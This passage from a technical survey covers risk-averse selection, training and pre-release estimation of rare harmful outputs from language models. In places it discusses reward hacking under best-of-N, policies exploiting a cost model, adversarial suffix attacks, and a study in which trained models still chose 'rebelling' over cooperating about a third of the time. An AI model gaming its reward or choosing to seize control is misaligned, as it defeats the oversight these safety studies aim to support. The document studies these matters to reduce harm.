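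They also measure the reward model's error by comparisons. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of random pairs that it orders wrongly. For any target policy $\pi^*$, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

$$N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal E_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the loss from reward hacking, which rises with N, and the second is the loss from not finding good answers, which falls with N. $\mathcal E_M$ is the target policy's probability in excess of $M$ times the reference policy's, summed over answers. Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of selecting from sampled answers has a substantially better worst-case guarantee, so best-of-N is close to optimal for win rate when N is tuned correctly.

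They also offer a variant that does not require a small pool. It draws N answers and returns one at random from the top-scoring fraction $1/M$. With N = 1,000 and M = 16, it picks from the top 63. No answer can become much more than 16 times as likely as it was before selection, however many the developer draws. In the invented-citation example, plain best-of-1,000 returns a flawed answer 99% of the time and this variant 8%. The rule mirrors CVaR, which averages the worst outcomes, because its average score in a large pool is the average of the best sixteenth.

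Sriraman and Block's analysis does not show that best-of-N is safe for rare harms, because win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. If 1% of a policy's answers lose every comparison, its win rate is the same whether those answers are dull or lethal. Sriraman and Block say that the earlier critique's examples, in which reward models are wrong about a few answers with extreme rewards, hardly affect the win rate. They also prove that a low rate of misordered pairs cannot by itself guarantee a good expected reward. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward agree, and both papers find tuned best-of-N to be optimal.

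### When pessimism loses good answers

Pessimistic rules reduce accuracy the most when the best answers are rare and the reward model scores them above the rest. Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem once in 200 attempts, and the reward model scores correct solutions 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5. The table shows the chance that each rule returns a correct solution from a large pool, with $\tau=0.1$ for the two weighted rules.

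| Rule | Chance of returning the rare high scorer |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 0.5% |
| Linear weighting | 0.8% |
| Random pick from the top sixteenth | 8% |
| Exponential weighting | 22% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 99% |

Linear weighting loses almost all the benefit of the large pool. But if the rare high scorers were answers with invented citations, the same percentages would be failure rates, and linear weighting would be the safest rule that uses the scores. Both cases have the same scores and therefore the same Hill estimate, so Best-of-Tails would apply the same degree of caution to each.

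Rules that use several scores per candidate can reject good answers in other ways. CVaR rejects an excellent answer if one of its eight scores is mistakenly low, as D's might be. A penalty for unusual answers, like the one in Caution, counts against an original proof as well as a bizarre mistake. RBoN's bonus for answers to which the reference policy assigns high probability has the same drawback.

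To decide how much pessimism a task needs, a developer must check whether the top-scoring answers are good. Where an answer key exists, they can measure accuracy at several pool sizes and use the size where it peaks. For open-ended prompts, they need people to rate the answers that each rule selects from large pools. Ratings of randomly drawn answers aren't enough, because in the citation example only 1 in 200 such answers has the flaw, yet best-of-1,000 selects a flawed answer almost every time.

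## Training a model to improve its worst outputs

Careful selection can only return an answer the model has already produced, and it requires generating extra answers for every request. Training can instead make bad answers rarer. Ordinary training raises the average score, so a developer who wants to improve the worst answers has to change which answers the model learns from.

### The CVaR gradient

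In reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an update changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the average reward, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of answer $y$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

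The gradient of CVaR follows from the trial-threshold formula in three steps:

1. Hold the threshold $\eta$ fixed. Maximising the formula is then ordinary training with $-\max(\eta-R,0)/\alpha$ as the reward.
2. Apply the gradient above to this new reward, with $b=0$.
3. Set $\eta$ to the VaR. The VaR maximises the formula, so a tiny change in $\eta$ hardly alters its value, and the gradient can ignore the fact that the VaR moves as the model learns.

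The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)-R,\,0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Answers above the VaR have a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them, whether they are excellent or barely adequate. Answers below it have negative weights, so the update makes them less likely. Other answers become more likely only because probabilities sum to one. In a batch of 100 answers with distinct scores and α = 0.1, the ten worst form the tail. The best of those ten is exactly at the VaR and also has a weight of zero, so only nine answers contribute to the update. At α = 0.01, the batch would need 1,000 answers for nine to contribute.

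The problem is worse early in training. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. At α = 0.1 the VaR is 0. Every failure scores exactly the VaR and every success scores above it, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from its successes. Unless a penalty for drifting from the reference policy breaks the ties, the gradient stays at zero until the model succeeds more than 90% of the time.

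### Adding caution gradually

Chaudhary and colleagues designed their risk-averse fine-tuning around this problem. They start from a model that has already learned to imitate positive or non-toxic text, so it produces some successes from the outset. They then train on every answer for the first $i_0$ updates and afterwards drop the best answers at a steady rate. If a batch has $B$ answers and the schedule reaches its target at update $i_1$, the number of lowest-scoring answers used at update $i$ in between is

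$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B\cdot\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{i-i_0}{i_1-i_0}\Big)\Big\rceil .$$

With a batch of 100 and α = 0.2, the number falls from 100 to 20.

The method trains on the remaining answers with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), rather than the CVaR gradient. PPO compares each answer's return with a learned estimate of the expected return, so the better answers among the bad ones can still become more likely.

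Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to finish film reviews positively, or finish comments and web text without toxicity. The table shows the average score on the hardest prompts (higher is better).

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
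| GPT-2, web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The toxicity gains are several times the variation between the three training runs. The GPT-2 film result is less certain, because the scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 between runs. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

The risk-averse models also scored higher than the ordinary ones over all prompts. As with DARC, caution alone can't explain a higher average, so part of the gain probably comes from more practice on hard prompts. The result is still useful, but the models didn't give up average quality for a better tail. A sensitivity test used large values of α, from 0.4 down to 0.2, so the "tail" was a fifth or more of all answers.

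Better scores did not always mean better text. One prompt is a review describing a film as awful and its plot as stupid, which breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", and the sentiment score rose from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69 for the continuation. The continuation contradicts the rest of the review, but the scorer measures only sentiment. GPT-2's perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probability to well-written human text, increased from 44.3 to 47.4.

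### One model with adjustable caution

Risk-averse fine-tuning fixes α before training, so a developer who wants a cautious medical assistant and a freer writing assistant has to train two models. Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned method instead trains one model that takes α as an input, drawing a value of α along with the prompt at each training step. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. In the smallest model they tested, Pythia-70M, this adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time.

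A second network learns the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and each α, so there is no need to estimate a quantile from a few answers. At α = 0.1, each answer above the threshold raises it by one unit and each answer below lowers it by nine, so the changes balance when a tenth of the answers fall below it. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each α, this approach beat Chaudhary and colleagues' selection of the lowest-scoring answers in most comparisons.

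They trained the adjustable model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The CVaR values below are for a task of answering potentially harmful prompts and use the cost model's score with its sign reversed, so higher is safer.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
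| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separately trained ones, but so does the cautious model trained only at α = 0.1. The cautious model trails the adjustable one by 0.02 to 0.06 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs. On this task, a developer could train just the cautious model. Adjustability made more difference on film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 and the cautious one 0.79, though these scores also varied by 0.20 or more between runs.

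It is also odd that the model trained at α = 0.9 does worse at α = 0.8 than the one trained at α = 0.1. The scores leave out the drift penalty, so the cautious model may have moved further from the reference policy. They also measure only safety, so they can't show how much the extra caution reduces helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate answers for safety from 0 to 10 so that their results would depend less on the training scorer. On the harm task, the separately trained models beat the adjustable one in 52% to 56% of comparisons, which again suggests a small loss from sharing one model. However, a win rate measures only how often an answer is safer, so it doesn't show how bad the worst answers are.

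Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for values of α between the trained ones. If the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible CVaR at each trained value, and neighbouring values are at most $h$ apart, then it is within $\varepsilon+2Lh$ of the best everywhere between them, where $L$ is a constant. The bound doesn't apply below the smallest trained value, so a model trained on values down to 0.1 has no guarantee about the worst answer in 1,000. The method also doesn't determine which α to choose. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict users to a tested range in high-stakes uses, because changing α can make the model less cautious as well as more.

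### Targets for particular quantiles

Some developers may find it easier to set a target for the tail than to choose α. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced quantile-guided alignment in *Beyond Expectations*. The method lets a user request an improvement at any quantile, for one reward or several, and enforces these requests by adding terms to the reward.

A quantile target can become part of a reward because requiring the 0.05-quantile of scores to be at least 2 is essentially the same as requiring that at most 5% of answers score below 2. One standard way to enforce this limit is to subtract the same penalty from the reward for every answer that scores below 2, and raise the penalty until no more than 5% do. The training algorithm can stay the same.

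Like VaR, a single quantile target doesn't account for how bad results are beyond the quantile. Adding a second target at the 0.01-quantile would help, but would still set no minimum quality for the worst 1% of outputs. In experiments on conversation and code generation, Wang and colleagues report much better quality at the tails they targeted while maintaining overall performance.

### Searching for rare failures

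Penalties only work on answers that the model produces during training. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 64 contains one about every 156 batches. As training succeeds, the remaining failures become rarer still, and the model gets even fewer chances to unlearn them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second language model to find them. Their method, RePULSe, combines ordinary training with a step that makes the bad answers less likely:

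$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad \sigma(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}.$$

The distribution $\sigma$ favours low-reward answers that the model is still fairly likely to give. It is the same worst-case reweighting as in the dual form of the entropic value. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a reward of −5 and all the others have a reward of 3. With β = 1, the bad answers make up about 23% of $\sigma$, so a batch of 64 drawn from $\sigma$ would contain about 15 of them.

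Nobody can sample from $\sigma$ directly, so the second model learns to imitate it, and the algorithm reweights that model's answers to correct for the remaining mismatch. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with a loss that penalises it for missing any kind of bad answer, because if it produced only one kind, the main model would not learn to avoid the others. The second model has to keep training, since $\sigma$ changes whenever the main model improves.

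The first test of RePULSe used a setting where the failure probability could be calculated exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). A completion counted as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training quickly lowered the probability of a bad completion but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing that probability to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

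Two larger experiments used 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. SmolLM-135M wrote up to 20 tokens per answer and Llama-3.2-1B up to 100. An answer counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama, thresholds that Zhao and colleagues set after reading samples. All methods could draw the same number of answers, but RePULSe used half of them for the sampler, so it made only half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average return and bad answers, though for SmolLM only at the lower failure rates. One baseline looked for bad answers among the main model's own samples, so the learned sampler seems to help.

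RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of attacks on the main models, though Zhao and colleagues attacked only ten prompts. They used an algorithm that searches for a string of text to add to a prompt to provoke a bad answer, and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers fell below the threshold.

One-in-a-million failures motivate the method, but the final evaluations drew only 50,000 answers for SmolLM and 10,000 for Llama, too few to measure such a rate. The result also depends on training for long enough. With a lower drift penalty, the models took longer to converge, and ordinary training with twice as many passes over the prompts did far better than RePULSe. A model that already rarely fails may also give the sampler too little to learn from. A capable sampler would itself be dangerous, because it is meant to produce the worst answers it can.

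### Constraining the whole cost distribution

RAD, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, keeps average reward as the goal and adds its quantile-by-quantile constraint on costs. In full, it solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\mathrm{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

Here $w$ sets the weight on each quantile, as a spectrum does, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

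In each update, RAD samples answers from the new policy and estimates the quantiles of their costs. Each answer receives its reward plus a bonus for every quantile at or above its own cost, so less harmful answers get more bonuses. The size of each bonus depends on how much lowering that quantile would help satisfy the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues calculate this with entropy-regularised optimal transport, which matches the two sets of costs approximately, because exact sorting does not give smooth gradients. If the policy violates the constraint, the algorithm raises the weight on all the bonuses.

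This constraint does not count the quantiles where the new policy is worse, as the earlier example with CVaR weights showed. The full improvement of $\kappa$ is guaranteed only if the new policy is no worse than the reference at every quantile with positive weight.

The exact constraint does not push the policy towards that condition. Where the new policy is worse, $(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}-Q_{\mathrm{new}})_+$ is zero and stays at zero after a small improvement, so the bonus provides no training signal where the policy most needs correcting. The blurred matching, which is meant to make the calculation smooth, restores some of that signal. A constraint on the weighted gains minus the weighted losses would enforce the promised improvement directly. It would also be an ordinary limit on a spectral risk measure and would not require dominance.

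For their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions and then trained it further on BeaverTails data. The reference policy had an average cost of about 0, and the cost model rated 55% of its answers safe. The researchers required an improvement of 10 from RAD and set Safe RLHF's ceiling on average cost at −10, so that the two methods had comparable targets.

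The table compares RAD under seven weightings with Safe RLHF, which had 93% of its answers rated safe. A positive difference means RAD had the lower cost, and ± marks the standard deviation over three training runs. The linear, power, exponential and Wang weightings all give more weight to more harmful answers. The weighted differences are on a different scale for each weighting, so they can't be compared between rows.

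| RAD weighting | Rated safe | Difference in average cost | Difference in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 |
| VaR | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |
| CVaR | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 |
| Wang | 96% | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 |

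Compared with Safe RLHF, CVaR weighting gave a better tail and a worse average, as theory predicts. Measured with CVaR weights, it reduced cost by about 140 units from the reference policy, while Safe RLHF's reduction works out at about 83. Average cost fell by 127 units with CVaR weighting and 139 with Safe RLHF. The CVaR-weighted model also won fewer than half of its helpfulness comparisons with Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model. Exponential and Wang weights produced smaller tail improvements relative to the variation between runs, but helpfulness was roughly equal to Safe RLHF's and average cost was not clearly worse. VaR weighting did poorly on every measure in the table.

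### Scoring with the training cost model

All the figures in that table come from the cost model used to train the policies. Suppose this model rates harmful instructions as safe whenever they begin with a warning. Adding a warning would lower an answer's measured cost, so training would make such answers more common. The measured tail would improve even though the instructions were as dangerous as before. The rise from 93% to 97% rated safe could mean that the policy now gives fewer than half as many harmful answers, or that it has learned to produce more answers that the cost model wrongly rates safe. Testing on new prompts can't distinguish these explanations if the same model scores the answers.

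Chittepu and colleagues ran a more independent test on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Neither the policies nor the cost model had trained on these prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared two answers at a time and chose the less harmful one.

| RAD weighting | Wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| VaR | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
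| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Wang | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

CVaR's lead of 3.7 points is well within the variation between runs, since its win and loss rates had standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points. Power weighting had the clearest lead, at 9.7 points with standard deviations below 3. Against the reference policy, the CVaR version won 73% of comparisons and Safe RLHF won 68%. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from having a constraint on harm, and only a little from focusing that constraint on the worst outputs.

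Both the prompts and the judge changed on HarmBench, so the weaker result there does not prove that RAD exploited its cost model. Pairwise wins also do not measure severity, so they can fail to show an improvement in the tail. A better test would calculate CVaR from severity ratings of many answers to the same prompts, made by people or by a judge that was not used in training.

### Objectives that favour the best attempt

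Some training methods emphasise a model's best outputs instead of its worst. For maths and programming, developers may care about pass@k, which measures whether at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, note that training for pass@k is equivalent to training for use with best-of-N selection. Best-of-N gives the answer at quantile $q$ a weight of $Nq^{N-1}$, which rises towards the best answers, whereas a spectral risk measure gives more weight to the worst. At N = 8, the worst half of answers has a total weight of 0.4%, so a model could give terrible answers half the time with almost no effect on the best-of-N objective.

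An example from Takakura and colleagues makes the effect easy to calculate. Answers are numbers $y$ from 0 to 1. One user's reward is $1-y^2$, so they want 0, and another's is $1-(1-y)^2$, so they want 1. Training on the average of the two rewards produces 0.5 every time, which gives each user a reward of 0.75. Training for best-of-two selection spreads the answers evenly from 0 to 1. A user who can pick the better of two answers from this second model gets 0.83 on average, but one who sees a single answer gets only 0.67. Whether the second model is better than the first depends on whether somebody selects from its outputs, so a tail estimate for the raw model describes the product only if users receive its answers without selection.

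### Teaching a model to choose cautiously

All these methods apply a developer's attitude to risk to the model's answers. The model itself need not be cautious. A model that rarely writes anything harmful could still recommend a reckless bet, and one that handles bets prudently could sometimes recommend a fatal dose of a drug.

Kristina Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the model's own choices between gambles in *Out-of-distribution generalization of risk aversion in language models*, a workshop paper cited in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They asked whether risk aversion could serve as a backup if an AI system turned out to have the wrong goals. A system that gains less from each extra unit of money or computing power than from the last should prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing everything. Expected utility with a concave utility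 function produces this preference without CVaR or any other weighting of quantiles.

Developers can't safely or affordably train on real choices with enormous stakes, so Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, only on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on choices with astronomically large prizes, in which one option stood for cooperating with humans and the other for rebelling.

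| Training on low-stakes gambles | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Activation steering adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. Another method, tie training, also reached about 70%. The learned caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money, and scores on a test of general knowledge did not decline significantly. Results were similar for smaller and larger Qwen models and for models from Google and Meta.

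The rise from 2% to 70% is large, especially since the test prizes were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. But the best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time, far too often for a failsafe. A separate reward model, trained to recognise suitably cautious reasoning, preferred it to reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising a cautious answer is easier than producing one, so this score is only weak evidence of how often the model itself would choose the safe option. The test choices were also written descriptions, with no real resources at stake.

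## Estimating rare harm before release

If training makes severe failures rarer, it also makes them harder to measure. Before a developer claims, ahead of release, that a model rarely does serious harm, they need to know how strong a claim a test of a given size can support, and whether a better-designed test can support a stronger one.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a developer tests $n$ answers and finds none of them harmful. If the true rate of harm is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

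$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of upper bound on the harm rate to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026) notes that, by the exact formula, 29 trials with no harm put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million such trials.

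AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

Kaur argues that such tests are still worth running for common harms. A run of 520 clean trials is 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same run is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When the higher of the two rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds in favour of a rate half as high.

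The trials also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 trials, but if the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the other nine answers to each prompt add no information. The bound on the share of bad prompts is then 1%, not 0.1%.

Published results often leave out the information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times, so neither figure counts independent trials. A "0%" reported without counts is even less informative, because four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

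### How few answers a CVaR estimate uses

An estimate of CVaR at tail level α averages only the worst $\alpha n$ of $n$ answers. At α = 0.01, a test of 1,000 answers gives ten to average. Banks have similarly little data, since a twelve-month stress period has about 250 trading days, and the worst 2.5% is about six days.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a harm score of 100 and the others score 0. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 10. The table shows what we would find by testing 1,000 answers.

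| Costly answers in the sample | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 10 |
| 2 | 18% | 20 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 30 or more |

More than a third of such tests would find no tail risk at all. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula from which the standard error of a CVaR estimate in large samples follows:

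$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(C,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C))\big)}{\alpha\sqrt n}.$$

In this example, the standard error with 1,000 answers is 10, as large as the CVaR itself. Reducing it to 1 takes 100,000 answers. The formula also fails if the sample contains no costly answer, because the sample's standard deviation is then zero, and so is the estimated error.

A safer calculation for a clean sample combines the 3/n rule with the highest possible harm score. If no answer can score above 100, then 1,000 answers that all score zero bound the CVaR at $0.003\times100/0.01 = 30$. Without a maximum score, a clean sample gives no upper bound on CVaR, because the next answer could be arbitrarily bad.

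### Sampling where harm is more common

Importance sampling gets more information from each answer. It draws answers from a second distribution $Q$, the *proposal*, in which harm is more common, and then corrects for the difference. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the model being tested, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The rate of harm is

$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y),$$

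so an average over $k$ answers drawn from $Q$ estimates it:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, and the proposal distribution makes each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, so a fifth of its answers are harmful. Of 500 answers drawn from the proposal, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000. The typical error is about 9% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that accuracy, and a plain sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

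A real proposal will raise the probability of some kinds of harm more than others. Suppose half of the model's harmful answers are blunt, and the proposal produces plenty of them. The other half are plausible-looking mistakes, with a probability of one in 20,000 under the model but only one in 100,000 under the proposal. A sample of 500 then misses the second kind 99.5% of the time. The estimate comes out at about half the true rate, with no sign in the sample that anything is missing. In the few samples that do include such a mistake, it has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. These errors cancel over many repetitions, so the estimator is unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low.

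The same weights can be used to estimate severity. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR depends on the average of $\max(C-\eta,0)$, so an auditor can replace $h$ with that excess and estimate CVaR from answers sampled from the proposal. The main experiments on language models have estimated only how often harm occurs.

### Repeated questions to models that usually refuse

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any wording designed to bypass the models' safeguards. They took one "greedy" answer to each question, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each question, and an automated judge decided which were harmful.

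| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of questions | 99.5% of questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per question would miss most of these failures. It could also mislead someone comparing models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B until each question was sampled about 1,000 times, at which point it gave harmful answers to more.

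A question with a harm rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so the last column is not a failure rate. Likewise, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never fails. The column's reliability therefore depends on the judge's false-alarm rate.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of each model as the proposal distribution. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, tested on 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. Its advantage was largest when the bad behaviour was rarest.

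The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. At a rate of one in 10,000, the plain sample contains one harmful answer on average, and Angell and colleagues left out questions for which it contained none. For one question to Phi-4, they report an estimate of five in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can use it only with the developer's cooperation or on an open model.

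A separate test was less favourable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the estimator on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and compared the result with that from 10,000 plain samples.

| Kind of request | Harm rate from 10,000 plain samples | Error of Angell and colleagues' estimator | Error of weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
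| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

For the first two kinds of request, harm is common enough that an estimate from 1,024 plain samples would typically be off by only 16% to 19%, so importance sampling offered no advantage. The plain rate in the third row is based on only 25 harmful answers, so it has a typical error of 20%.

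Liu, Didier and their co-authors propose the weighted ensemble as an alternative. It samples only from the original model, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The samples remain useful if the definition of harm later widens. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling from a small story-writing model, estimates from reused importance samples were 58% too low, while the best weighted-ensemble versions were within about 2%. An auditor who broadens the definition of harm should therefore draw new importance samples.

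Estimators can also fail by returning zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger a rare output often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Of the two methods that avoided this, one tended to overestimate. It usually did worse when the scoring penalised over- and underestimates about equally, but it could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily. Penalising underestimates more seems more appropriate for a release decision, since an overestimate leads to extra checks and an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

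### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword each of 309 of the questions 25 times, without trying to make them more provocative. Rewording often changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

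The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked the worst rewordings with plain sampling. They drew 100 answers to each of 100 questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the questions with the original wording and to 61% with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what users will experience.

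### Forecasting the worst of many new queries

A developer can test only some of the queries that users will send. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If one test query in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, a set of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query. A set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one.

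Angell and colleagues applied this formula to their 7,725 rewordings. They used 30% to estimate $F$, and the forecasts for the remaining 70% were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so many of the "unseen" queries were probably variants of questions in the test set. The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst query tested, because above that level the estimated $F$ is 1 and the forecast chance is zero.

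Extreme value theory deals with this by extrapolating the tail. Averages of many independent draws tend towards a normal distribution. In a similar way, the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, fits a transformed version of each query's harm probability $p$. With $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, the tail then follows a straight line:

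$$\log \Pr(\psi>s)\approx b-a\,s.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest values of $\psi$ in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

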